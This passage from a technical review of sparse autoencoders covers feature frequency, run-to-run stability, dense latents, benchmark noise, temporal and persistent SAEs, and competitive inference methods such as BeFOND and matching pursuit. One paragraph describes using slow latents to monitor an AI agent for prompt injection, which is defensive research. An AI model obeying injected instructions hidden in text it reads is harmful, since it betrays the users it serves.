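A dictionary's width and L0 determine how often its latents fire on average. With 16,384 latents and 64 active per token, the average latent fires on 64/16,384 = 0.39% of tokens. A feature present on one token in a million would be about 4,000 times rarer than that. With 524,288 latents and the same L0, it would be about 120 times rarer than average. Some latents can fire much less often than the average, but a wider dictionary can hold more of them.

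If feature frequencies follow Zipf's law and a dictionary covers the most common features first, doubling its width halves the frequency of the rarest feature it covers. Chanin and colleagues cite Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet as evidence that even extremely wide dictionaries miss features. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) adds that the training text matters as much as the architecture. A dictionary trained on specialised text may seem better designed only because its training text contained more examples of the relevant concepts.

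A clear example of a missing rare concept comes from images. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched SAE latents to labelled properties of birds. Very few of the birds had purple underparts, and none of the four images retrieved for that property showed it. The study attributes this failure to the SAE having too few examples to learn a dedicated latent. This one case does not show how coverage varies with frequency, and the language-model studies described so far do not measure coverage against both frequency and width.

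Comparing training runs provides indirect evidence. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. They used the same data in the same order for every SAE and varied only the random starting weights. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had an atom with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to that latent's atom, and unstable if at most 5% did.

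About 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable. Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and were less likely to have high values when active. Their automated descriptions more often referred to fragments of words, while those of stable latents more often referred to phrases. Removing unstable latents harmed reconstruction and prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one to compensate for the difference in frequency.

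Slow learning of rare features is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A latent that fires on 0.18% of tokens gets 1.8 million training examples in the billion-token training run. When Gerasimov and colleagues extended training to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% instead of falling to zero.

Overlap could also explain why some latents are unstable. Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, but the space they spanned was similar in every run and had fewer effective dimensions than the space of the stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 synthetic features, 20 of them in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane did so only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of atoms can describe a plane containing that many features, and each run may find a different set. In GPT-2,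 the latents that fail to reappear thus tend to be both rarer and packed into fewer dimensions, and the comparison doesn't show how much each property contributes.

The type of SAE also matters a great deal:

| SAE on GPT-2, layer 7 | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
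| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

Agreement between runs does not prove that a dictionary is correct, because an L1 penalty can lead every run to the same absorbed solution. An architecture with less agreement between runs can also recover the true features better. On Pythia-160M at an L0 of about 32, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports a consistency score between runs of 0.82 for ReLU SAEs, 0.78 for TopK SAEs and 0.67 for Matryoshka SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true features best on SynthSAEBench.

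### Signals too frequent for a sparse code

Some latents fire on a large share of all tokens, even though the code is meant to be sparse. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether training creates these dense latents (defined as firing on more than 10% of tokens). They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, removed the space spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. Removing the space spanned by an equal number of other latents did not have this effect, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents. The activations themselves must therefore contain the dense signals.

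Most dense latents, especially those active on more than 30% of tokens, come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent cannot take negative values, so a signal that can be positive or negative needs two of them. One pair closely follows how uncertain the model is about its next word, and removing one of the two latents changed that uncertainty. Other dense latents track the position of a token in a sentence or text, or promote words that start with a certain letter.

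A weak dense signal can benefit the dictionary more than a strong rare feature. By the earlier formula for the benefit of an atom, with λ = 0.4, a feature with a strength of 0.5 on every token is almost 30 times as valuable as one with a strength of 1 on one token in a thousand. Under a TopK limit, dense latents also leave fewer active latents for rarer features. Thirty latents that each fire on 30% of tokens would use nine of the allowed active latents on an average token.

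Changes in a dense signal's strength may protect it from absorption, even though it accompanies nearly every other feature, which could otherwise make it easy to absorb. In the toy experiments, absorption was only partial when the parent's strength varied.

### Probes, labels and benchmarks

All these measurements use a proxy for the true feature: a probe in the spelling test, a human label in the bird study, and the atoms of another SAE in the comparison of training runs. A probe can detect information the model never uses. Chanin and colleagues reduced this risk by checking that removing the absorbing latent changed the model's answer, but few other concepts have such a clear answer to check.

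Descriptions written by a language model are a weaker substitute. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 model with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. Automated descriptions could still score highly at predicting the activity of these SAEs' latents. The problem was visible in the SAEs' low stability, as few of their latents reappeared across runs.

Noise also limits comparisons between SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited SAEBench, the most widely used set of tests, by scoring one Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random seeds. It used the spread of those scores to calculate how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable.

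| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying text from five latents, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated descriptions | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Removing a spurious correlation, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Disrupting one class but not others, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For the last test, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score. With 500 latents removed, scores on the last two tests fell as the SAEs trained, which would make an untrained SAE look better than a trained one. The evidence that L0 is often too low comes from the classification benchmark used for the first row, which was the most reliable of those audited.

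Scores also vary with the training seed. The audit covered four similar Matryoshka SAE designs, each trained from three seeds. Only seven of 34 scores differed clearly between the designs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other scores, a different design scored best with each seed. A small advantage for a new SAE in a single run is therefore weak evidence that its design recovers more features.

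The audit did not cover the absorption test because that test diagnoses one specific failure and does not measure overall quality. David Chanin wrote the audit and co-wrote the studies on absorption, hedging and low L0, so much of the evidence on co-occurring features comes from overlapping teams. The absorption results point in the same direction across many SAEs, but the exact rates depend on thresholds the researchers chose by inspecting examples.

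## Measurements on language-model dictionaries: features that depend on context

The first letter of a word belongs to a single token, while a text's topic or speaker can stay the same for hundreds of tokens, and the current word may give no hint of it.

"Context" means different things in the two fields. In a competitive circuit, a unit's response to the same local input changes with what else is present, as in surround suppression. In a language model, context is the earlier text. Attention layers carry information from earlier tokens into the current activation, so a topic introduced fifty tokens ago may still be present there as a direction. If so, a standard SAE can represent the topic when its dictionary has a latent for it and that latent fires.

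### A penalty that ignores order

The loss of an SAE on a text is the sum of its losses on the separate tokens. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show that minimising this sum amounts to assuming the prior

p(a₁, …, a_T) ∝ Πₜ exp(−λR(aₜ)),

where aₜ is the code for token t and R is the sparsity penalty on one code. As with the prior over latents, a product of separate factors implies independence. Under this prior, the fact that a text was about chemistry at token 99 does not make chemistry more likely at token 100.

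This assumption fits persistent features badly. Suppose a topic is active on 10% of tokens, in runs averaging 50 tokens. Recording where the topic is active takes 0.47 bits per token with a code that treats tokens as independent, but only 0.035 bits per token with one that accounts for the runs.

The order of the tokens has no effect on the loss either, because rearranging the activations and their codes together leaves every term of the sum unchanged. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* proves this for image patches, and the same argument applies to text. Training often discards the order anyway. For example, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, trained their standard SAEs on individual tokens in random order.

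Treating tokens independently penalizes fifty firings in a row the same as fifty scattered ones, but it prevents the code from combining weak evidence across tokens. If a topic has a strength of 0.3 on each of 50 tokens and the soft threshold is 0.4, its latent stays at zero on all 50. If the run shared one coefficient and incurred the penalty only once, the best value would be 0.3 − 0.4/50 = 0.292, almost the true strength.

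### How activations change over a text

Lubana and colleagues tested the assumption on two language models. At each position in a text, they estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activations, which is roughly the number of independent ways the activations vary across texts. This dimension rose steadily with position. The correlation between activations a fixed distance apart also changed with position. In artificial data built to have constant statistics, both measures stayed nearly constant.

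A combination of the preceding 500 activations could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current one. This figure overstates how well earlier activations predict the current one, because the calculation uses the current activation to choose the best combination. Even 500 random directions would account for 22% of the variance if it were spread evenly across Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions.

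Lubana and colleagues conclude that later tokens need more latents, whereas the SAE prior implies the same number throughout. The evidence is indirect, because intrinsic dimension measures variety across texts and could rise without any single activation containing more features. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs can also use more latents on later tokens if the activations require it.

*Priors in Time* also shows that if activations vary locally in m dimensions and an SAE may use at most m latents, then an accurate SAE must use different sets of latents for some activations that are very close together. For example, suppose a model arranges the days of the week around a circle, and the SAE may use one latent at a time. One latent can reproduce only points along a single ray, so the active latent must keep changing around the circle. The limit on active latents causes this switching, so an exact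 solver would have the same problem, and a memory of earlier tokens would not remove it.

### Separating the predictable from the new

Temporal Feature Analysis, the method that Lubana and colleagues propose, splits each activation into two parts:

xₜ ≈ Φpₜ + Φnₜ.

An attention layer compares the current activation with earlier ones and combines their codes into the predictable part, pₜ. The method subtracts Φpₜ from the activation, and an ordinary TopK or BatchTopK encoder turns the remainder into the new part, nₜ. Only nₜ has to be sparse and is assumed to be independent over time. Capparelli and colleagues divided the code similarly in their model of visual cortex, where one image patch supplied part of its neighbour's code.

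On web text, the method reconstructed Gemma-2-2B's activations as accurately as a BatchTopK SAE. The predictable part made up about 80% of the reconstruction by length but explained only 17% of the variance on its own, compared with 66% for the new part. This is possible because a component that hardly changes from token to token explains little variance, even if it is large.

To find out which signals each code captures, Lubana and colleagues split the activations into a slowly changing part and a quickly changing part of equal energy. They then compared each code with both parts using a similarity score from 0 to 1.

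| Code | Similarity to slow part | Similarity to fast part |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAEs | 0.35 to 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| New part | 0.19 | 0.75 |

Standard SAEs therefore favour fast signals but do not lose slow ones entirely. The predictable part's high score is partly expected, because a weighted average of earlier codes tends to change slowly whatever it contains.

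A stricter test used a structure that existed only in the context. The model read a 500-token random walk over a small graph whose nodes were ordinary words, such as "apple" and "car", and its next-word predictions came to follow the graph. The predictable code reproduced the graph's layout clearly, while standard SAEs did so only partly. The researchers then edited the final activation to resemble another node's. With the predictable code, the model's predictions changed as the graph implied for four of the nine nodes. None of the other codes allowed such edits.

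These gains depend on giving up sparsity in the predictable part. Luo and colleagues trained their own version with 16,384 latents on Gemma-2-2B, and its full code had about 3,700 non-zero entries per token. The model explained 62% of the variance, compared with 73% for a BatchTopK SAE. Its attention layer added about a billion parameters. They trained it on half as many tokens as Lubana and colleagues used, which may account for some of the difference in accuracy.

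The two parts also compete during training. In Llama models, the new part often became dominant late in training and left the predictable part little to explain. Lubana and colleagues fixed this by replacing TopK with BatchTopK. At a layer about four-fifths of the way through Llama, the predictable part never became dominant. They suggest that late layers discard context that isn't needed to predict the next word, in which case a standard SAE may suit those layers well.

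### Contextual latents without a memory

In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) changed the training but not the encoder. They reserved 20% of the latents for high-level features and required these latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, as in a Matryoshka SAE. They also added a loss term that is lower when the high-level code resembles the previous token's code more than it resembles codes from other texts. Without the comparison to other texts, a code that never changed would minimize this term.

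The researchers tested the SAEs on exam questions from many subjects. They trained probes on a few latents at a time to identify each token's subject, question and part of speech. On both Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, the Temporal SAE did clearly better than standard SAEs on subject and question, and about as well on part of speech. On Gemma, it explained 75% of the variance, versus 76% for BatchTopK.

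Two variations on Pythia-160M suggest that contextual and local features compete for space in the dictionary. When the loss compared each token with a random recent token instead of the previous one, the score for identifying the question rose by 0.11 and the score for part of speech fell by 0.10. Making half of the latents high-level raised the first score by 0.09 and lowered the second by 0.08.

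After training, a Temporal SAE encodes one token at a time in a single pass, just as a standard SAE does. Its better results therefore cannot come from storing information from earlier tokens. Each activation already contained the contextual information, but standard training had not produced latents that expressed it compactly. When Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated texts, some latents kept firing after the subject changed, which also suggests that the model's activations still contained information about the old subject.

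### How long features last

Luo and colleagues measured persistence in standard SAEs trained on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. For a latent that fires at token t, they projected later activations onto its atom and calculated

R(τ) = (mean projection τ tokens later − overall mean) / (mean projection at firing − overall mean).

If a latent's projection averages 0.1 overall, 1.1 when it fires and 0.4 ten tokens later, then R(10) = 0.3. The researchers compared ordinary documents with sequences of sentences taken from different documents. These sequences preserve the continuity within each sentence but not the topic from one sentence to the next.

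Persistence fell roughly as τ^(−0.32) in ordinary documents, where it was still above zero after 512 tokens, and roughly as τ^(−0.9) in the mixed sequences. By these formulas, 26% of the persistence at one token would remain after 64 tokens in an ordinary document, compared with 2% in a mixed sequence. Persistence measures the signal along an atom, whether or not its latent fires again. Other features of the same topic may overlap with the atom, so the result does not prove that the original feature persisted.

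Another experiment tested whether a latent's past activity contains anything the SAE misses at the current token. Luo and colleagues added each latent's earlier value to the current reconstruction, with a learned weight for each latent. Values from the previous token removed 0.6% to 0.9% of the reconstruction error on Pythia and about 0.4% on Gemma, where values from 16 tokens earlier removed about 0.02%. Activity from unrelated text gave no improvement, so the very small effect is real. Letting a past latent also restore other directions helped most when those directions were close to its own.

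### Giving each latent a memory

A Persistent SAE adds a running average to each latent. If aⱼ(t) is the latent's new activity, the decoder receives

hⱼ(t) = mⱼhⱼ(t − 1) + (1 − mⱼ)aⱼ(t),

where training sets the memory coefficient mⱼ between 0 and 0.999. A latent with a coefficient of 0.13, about the median for Pythia-160M, keeps 13% of its value after one token and less than 2% after two. Larger models had longer memories, with a median of 0.34 for Pythia-12B. Among the slow latents that Luo and colleagues list for Gemma-2-2B, one for cosmology has the highest coefficient, 0.918. Its value halves in about eight tokens.

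A running average with even a short memory can turn a latent's scattered firings into a steady signal. In a sequence made from four subjects, the running averages of the slowest 1% of latents were more similar between tokens from the same subject than between tokens from different subjects, with a gap in similarity of 0.57. The gap was 0.03 when measured on the same latents' momentary activity.

Luo and colleagues also used slow latents to monitor an AI agent for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. They trained a probe at the end of the hidden text and applied it up to 350 tokens later. Its accuracy fell towards chance with standard SAEs but remained higher with slow latents. A latent whose activation halves every eight tokens would retain almost nothing from 350 tokens earlier, so its signal must come mainly from repeated firing, which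 is possible only if the language model itself carries the information forward.

In the closest existing test of missing memory, Luo and colleagues added running averages to a trained BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B while keeping its encoder fixed. They then measured how well a probe could identify a token's subject, where a score of 0.5 is chance.

| Code | Variance explained | Subject score, 1% of latents | Subject score, all latents |
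|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK SAE | 73% | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Same SAE with learned memories | 73% | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Same SAE with every memory set to 0.9 | 25% | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Persistent SAE | 73% | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The 1% are the slowest latents in the rows with learned memories and random latents in the other rows. Adding learned memories to the SAE after it was trained barely helped, so Luo and colleagues conclude that the encoder and the memories must be trained together.

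In the last column, a standard SAE's code for a single token identifies the subject fairly well, with a score of 0.79. Averaging the code over several tokens raises the score to 0.91, higher than the Persistent SAE's. The standard SAE therefore retains information about the subject but spreads it over many latents, with no small group that an analyst could read as the subject.

### A parallel in images

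Vision models divide an image into patches, and a standard SAE encodes each patch separately, as if the patches were independent. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* shows that this assumption fails too. In DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, a patch's neighbours predicted its activation better than as many random patches from the same image did.

The study's Spatial SAE gives each patch a smooth code and a local code. A penalty makes the smooth codes of neighbouring patches more similar, while the local codes are encouraged to differ. On synthetic images with known concepts, it recovered the concepts better than standard SAEs in 288 of 300 settings, averaged over four types of SAE.

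This figure exaggerates the benefit of the spatial penalty, because on the synthetic data the Spatial SAE received the true smooth and local parts as separate inputs. In a follow-up with TopK SAEs, a model with the separate inputs but no penalty beat the standard SAE in 98% to 99% of configurations. Adding the penalty to this model still improved the F1 score in 91% of configurations at the weakest setting and 79% at the strongest.

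On real DINOv2 activations, the Spatial SAE had to estimate both parts itself. With TopK, its best latent for each labelled class reached 65% of a linear probe's F1 score on average, compared with 58% for the standard SAE. Its reconstruction was worse, especially in fine detail, with the share of variance explained lower by 0.11 for patterns that varied slowly across the image and by 0.37 for those that varied fastest. The Temporal SAE showed a similar trade-off, capturing part-of-speech information less well when its loss reached further back in the text. In both cases, favouring agreement between neighbours weakened the features that distinguish them.

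### Inertia in a competitive circuit

An LCA has some memory without any added mechanism, because each unit's potential starts at the value it reached on the previous input. When Rozell and colleagues applied an LCA to video in 2008, its coefficients changed more smoothly and predictably from frame to frame than those of greedy algorithms, which choose atoms one at a time.

Part of this inertia comes from the leak. If a feature of strength 1 disappears, an isolated unit with a threshold of 0.4 keeps firing for 0.92τ while its potential decays. A hard threshold can preserve a feature for much longer. In the earlier example, the weak feature's unit stayed silent because the strong feature had appeared first. If the weak feature appears first, its unit is already active when the strong feature arrives. It stays active, and the circuit settles on the correct strengths of 1 and 0.55. A standard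 SAE produces the same code whichever feature appears first.

The LCA's objective, however, does not depend on the order of frames any more than the SAE's does, because the energy for one frame has no term for the previous frame. With a soft threshold and a single lowest-energy code, a circuit that has time to settle reaches that code regardless of its earlier inputs.

Text is less suited to such inertia than video, because neighbouring tokens can be entirely different words while neighbouring frames are usually similar. In the test with every memory set to 0.9, the subject became easier to identify, but latents for individual words also stayed active after their words had passed, and the variance explained fell from 73% to 25%.

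### Competition or missing memory

For broad features such as a text's subject, the evidence suggests that the dictionary's lack of memory is not the main problem. The Temporal SAE recovers these features from one activation at a time, and using past activity reduces reconstruction error by less than 1%. The language model's activations already contain much of the relevant information from earlier text. The standard objective does not reward gathering this information into a few steady latents, and the trade-off with part of speech suggests that local features compete with broad ones for the same space.

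There is less evidence about contextual features that are weak at every token. A Persistent SAE applies its threshold before averaging a latent's activity, so a topic too weak to fire at any single token never enters the running average. Temporal Feature Analysis does not threshold the earlier codes it combines, but its tests did not vary the strength of a known feature.

A direct experiment would add a known direction to real activations over a run of 50 tokens, at several strengths, and give a fixed dictionary an atom for it. With a TopK SAE, the two explanations predict different results when the feature's latent is silent:

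| Change | If other latents crowd the feature out | If the encoder lacks memory |
|---|---|---|
| Remove stronger features from the same tokens | The latent fires | The latent stays silent |
| Use an LCA that restarts at every token | The latent fires more often | Little change |
| Combine evidence from earlier tokens before selecting latents | Little change | The latent fires |
| Combine evidence from unrelated texts instead | Little change | The latent stays silent |

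Experiments should vary the length of the run independently of the feature's strength. If the encoder's limitation is a lack of memory, combining evidence should help more as the run continues, but removing competitors should have the same effect at the fifth token as at the fiftieth.

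## Experiments that change how features compete

Inspecting a finished dictionary can show that a feature is missing, but not whether competition removed it. A more direct test is to change the competition rule and see which failures lessen or worsen.

### Predictions

Adding lateral inhibition to an encoder should make false alarms between overlapping atoms rarer, because each active latent cancels the interference it causes. Absorption should remain because the objective still rewards it, and hedging should remain because the missing feature still has no latent.

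Inhibition might even make absorption easier. In a standard SAE, the parent latent stays inactive when a child is active only if training gives the parent's encoder weights a negative component along the child's direction, and the parent needs such a component for every child. In a circuit with inhibition, the overlap between the merged atom and the parent's atom suppresses the parent automatically.

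### How BeFOND infers a code

BeFOND, the iterative model of Vafaii and colleagues, has no encoder. Each latent is either on or off, and the model computes the probability rᵢ = σ(uᵢ) that it is on from a potential uᵢ. The potential starts at the value that matches the latent's prior probability. For noise of variance one, it then follows

duᵢ/dt = φᵢᵀx − ½‖φᵢ‖² − Σⱼ≠ᵢ φᵢᵀφⱼ rⱼ − β(uᵢ − uᵢ⁰).

The first two terms are positive when the input's projection onto the atom is more than half of what the feature would produce on its own. The summation term is the inhibition, which has the same form as in the LCA. The last term pulls the potential towards a reference value uᵢ⁰, with a strength set by β.

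In practice, the model moves the reference to the current potential after each round of updates, so evidence accumulates and the probabilities move towards 0 or 1. A latent counts as active if its final probability is above 0.5.

In the first update, every probability is still at its prior, so the inhibition is the same for every input and the update amounts to a single pass. From the second update on, the latents respond to one another.

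### Removing the inhibition as overlap rises

To isolate the effect of these interactions, Vafaii and colleagues trained BeFOND with and without them on SynthSAEBench data, using 4,096 latents and again reducing the number of dimensions to increase overlap. The match score is the mean correlation coefficient, which measures how well the learned atoms align with the true directions. A perfect score is 1.

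At 256 dimensions, the match score was 0.28 without interactions and 0.69 with inhibition. A version with only the excitatory interactions, which come from negative overlaps, also scored 0.28 and activated almost all 4,096 latents. Each version had only one training run, but BeFOND's scores varied by less than 0.01 across repeated runs in the main comparison.

The inhibition operated during training as well as testing, so it improved the atoms themselves. False alarms harm learning because an atom that activates when its feature is absent moves towards whatever else is in the input.

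Other methods were also sensitive to overlap, to different degrees:

| Method | Match score, 768 dimensions | Match score, 384 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.725 | 0.624 |
| Matryoshka | 0.756 | 0.623 |
| JumpReLU | 0.745 | 0.712 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.602 | 0.591 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.708 | 0.696 |
| Mean-field | 0.709 | 0.721 |
| BeFOND | 0.812 | 0.799 |

Vafaii and colleagues trained mean-field, another iterative model, with the Adam optimiser. The three iterative methods lost little accuracy when the number of dimensions halved, while BatchTopK and Matryoshka lost more than 0.1. But the L1 SAE, which has no inhibition, also stayed steady, though at a lower accuracy. At 256 dimensions, matching pursuit still scored 0.68, while mean-field fell to 0.47 and about 1,650 of its latents never fired. So inhibition helps a dictionary withstand overlap, but it does not guarantee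 that training succeeds.

A dictionary this narrow cannot reach a match score of 1. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, David Chanin describes training 4,096 atoms on the true feature activations of the same benchmark, which gave a score of only about 0.87. The atoms were therefore impure even with perfect inference, probably because of hedging.

### Rare features

Vafaii and colleagues also trained dictionaries with 16,384 latents, one for each true feature. They measured F1 separately for the rarest quarter of features.

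| Method | Match score | F1, all features | F1, rarest quarter | Latents that never fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1,672 |
| BatchTopK, retuned | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 504 |
| Matryoshka, retuned | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 495 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 2 |
| Mean-field | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 570 |
| BeFOND | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0 or 1 |

The retuned SAEs used a higher L0, a learning rate that fell late in training, and a rule to keep latents in use. These changes closed much of the gap without adding inhibition, so much of the plain SAEs' failure on rare features came from unused latents and poor settings. Each retuned result comes from a single run.

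BeFOND's advantage on rare features probably comes more from its learning rule than from its inhibition. It uses the natural gradient for both inference and learning, and after 1,000 updates it reached a match score of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.28 on the rarest quarter of features. A version with the same kind of inference but ordinary gradient descent for the dictionary still scored lower on both measures after 100,000 updates. This fits the theory that rare features slow down ordinary gradient descent. However, the two versions had separately tuned settings, and even the rarest features in this benchmark appear on about one input in 2,000.

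### Results on Gemma-2-2B

For language-model activations, Vafaii and colleagues used two tests. The first trains a classifier on one or five latents for each of 113 text-classification tasks. The second, RAVEL, edits latents to change one attribute of an entity without changing its other attributes. Its disentanglement score averages how often the edit makes the intended change and how well it preserves the other attributes.

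They trained every model except Gemma Scope on 50 million tokens from layer 12, after rescaling the activations to vary equally in all directions. With 524,288 latents, the results were:

| Method | Disentanglement | Accuracy, one latent | Accuracy, five latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 0.827 | 0.789 | 0.817 |
| BatchTopK | 0.748 | 0.773 | 0.814 |
| Matryoshka | 0.743 | 0.774 | 0.813 |
| Gemma Scope, best of those tested | 0.756 | 0.774 | 0.811 |
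| Mean-field | 0.685 | 0.751 | 0.786 |

BeFOND's clearest gain is in editing. In classification, it leads by 1.5 percentage points with one latent but only 0.3 with five, so the other SAEs contain nearly the same information but spread it over more latents. With 16,384 latents, BeFOND was slightly more accurate than BatchTopK when classifying with one latent, but worse at ordering examples by how likely they were to belong to the class. BeFOND's active latents all have values between 0.5 and 1 before rescaling, which may limit how finely they can rank examples.

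Widening the dictionary from 16,384 to 524,288 latents raised BeFOND's disentanglement score from 0.786 to 0.827 and BatchTopK's from 0.729 to 0.748. BeFOND may have gained more because wider dictionaries are more crowded, so inhibition should matter more, or because they contain rarer features, which the natural gradient helps to learn. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

The mean-field model also uses repeated inference, with 20 steps compared with BeFOND's ten, but it did worse than the ordinary SAEs, so iteration alone is not enough to improve on them. Unstable training may be part of the problem, since Vafaii and colleagues had to limit the model's gradients and skip some batches.

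They also varied the number of inference steps in trained BeFOND models while keeping the dictionary fixed. Classification accuracy peaked within the first few steps, but disentanglement generally kept improving. This fits the idea that detecting a concept requires little competition, while editing it requires a latent that does not also respond to related concepts.

BeFOND takes 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK on the same number of tokens. But after about 6 million tokens, its largest dictionary matched the single-latent accuracy of a Gemma Scope dictionary trained on 8 billion.

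Neither test measures absorption directly. BeFOND's prior treats latents as independent, so in theory it still rewards merging a parent with its child.

### Better inference on an existing dictionary

A simpler change would be to keep a trained SAE's dictionary and replace only its encoder. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) cites theory suggesting that the choice of inference method could matter a lot. If 100 of a million features are active at once, a nonlinear method needs roughly 920 dimensions to recover them, while a linear readout needs roughly 20,000. Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions lie between the two.

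In tests on synthetic activations with known features, replacing the encoder with FISTA did not meaningfully improve recovery, whether FISTA started from zero or from the SAE's own code. FISTA is an iterative algorithm that minimises the usual reconstruction error plus L1 penalty. Given the true dictionary, it produced codes that scored at least 0.95 on the same kind of match score for problems with 50 to 10,000 features, so the trained atoms were the main obstacle.

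Using FISTA while learning the dictionary worked well on small problems. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, the match score rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 once there were 1,000 training examples, and more data did not bring SAEs to that level. But with 10,000 features, the score fell to about 0.3. BeFOND handled more than 10,000 features on SynthSAEBench, but the data and the amount of training differ too much for a direct comparison.

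On Gemma-2-2B, Barin-Pacela and colleagues learned a dictionary of 16,384 atoms with FISTA. Classifiers that could use the whole code averaged 95.8% accuracy across eight datasets, versus 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for the raw activations. The gain over the SAE appeared on all eight datasets but was small.

The comparison in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders* (Sun, Wang and Hu, 2026) also gave mixed results. In Vafaii and colleagues' summary, iteratively refining a BatchTopK SAE's code improved reconstruction but hardly changed classification. On Pythia-160M, iterative inference made probes more selective and generally improved interventions, but it also left more of a standard SAE's latents unused.

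Better inference can help when the atoms are already nearly right. A commenter on Chanin's post described a correction that removes superfluous latents after an ordinary pass. It gives each active latent the score

sᵢ = φᵢᵀ(x − x̂) + aᵢ‖φᵢ‖²,

which is the projection that would remain on atom i if the code left that latent out. In the rainy-day example, TopK gave rain a value of 1 and the sprinkler 0.71. The scores are 0.5 for rain and 0 for the sprinkler, so a threshold just above zero removes only the sprinkler.

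This correction was part of an SAE that reached an F1 of 0.989 on SynthSAEBench, above the linear probes' 0.974. The result suggests that competition can help detect features more accurately than a single weighted sum does. But AI agents had searched for methods that scored well on this one benchmark, and nobody had yet tested the correction on a language model.

Chanin's AI agent came up with a similar idea, an encoder that refines its first estimate over a few steps. This improved F1 by a few percentage points. With more than three steps, however, the SAE explained more variance but matched the true features less well. On language models, the original step size seemed to break training, and the effect of smaller steps was hard to distinguish from noise.

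### Subtracting one atom at a time

Matching pursuit chooses one atom at a time and subtracts its contribution before choosing the next, so it combines inhibition with a strict limit on active latents. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) built this procedure into an SAE that also learns its dictionary.

Matching pursuit corrects TopK's error in the earlier three-atom example, where TopK chose the absent feature φ₂ instead of the weaker real feature φ₃. Matching pursuit chooses φ₁ first. Subtracting φ₁'s contribution lowers φ₂'s projection from 0.6 to 0, so φ₃ is chosen next.

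But the method cannot undo a bad first choice. In the earlier example of two real features that both overlap an absent one, the absent feature has the largest projection, so the encoder picks it first. An LCA with a hard threshold can avoid this error, because each unit's activity can still change as the others become active.

Costa and colleagues designed the method for hierarchies in which parent and child features are perpendicular but features on the same level may overlap. After each subtraction, the remainder is perpendicular to the atom just chosen, which makes the next atom more likely to come from a different level. In their synthetic hierarchies, matching pursuit preserved both the overlap within levels and the separation between them, while the other SAEs, including Matryoshka, did not. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also reports that, in small experiments on images of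 handwritten digits, the method overcame problems with overlapping atoms.

Chanin tested whether these advantages carry over to language models in *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (2025). He trained SAEs with about 32,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared designs at matched L0s of 85 and 265. Matching pursuit reconstructed the activations best, but it did worse than BatchTopK and Matryoshka at classifying text from one latent or from 16. It also had much more absorption than either. Chanin cautions that this was not a rigorous analysis.

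The increase in absorption fits the idea that inhibition can make merging easier. When parent and child are both present at strength 1, the projection is 1.41 onto the merged atom and 1 onto the parent's atom. Matching pursuit picks the merged atom, which leaves no residual, so training doesn't have to adjust any encoder weights to keep the parent latent inactive. Chanin similarly suggests that a more flexible encoder is better at exploiting absorption to improve reconstruction.

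Choosing each atom takes as much computation as a complete pass through a standard SAE. Training a matching pursuit SAE took around 24 hours on one GPU, compared with about two for a standard SAE. A variant that always chose 85 atoms trained more than three times faster and reconstructed slightly better. Every latent in the matching pursuit SAEs fired at least once.

### Tied encoders

A tied encoder uses the atoms as its weights, which removes the freedom a standard SAE needs for absorption. If the parent's atom is f₁ and the child's direction is perpendicular to it, the parent latent receives the same input whether or not the child is present. With a fixed threshold, it cannot fire for the parent alone without also firing when parent and child occur together. An atom that merged the two would then add the parent a second time, and the reconstruction would overshoot.

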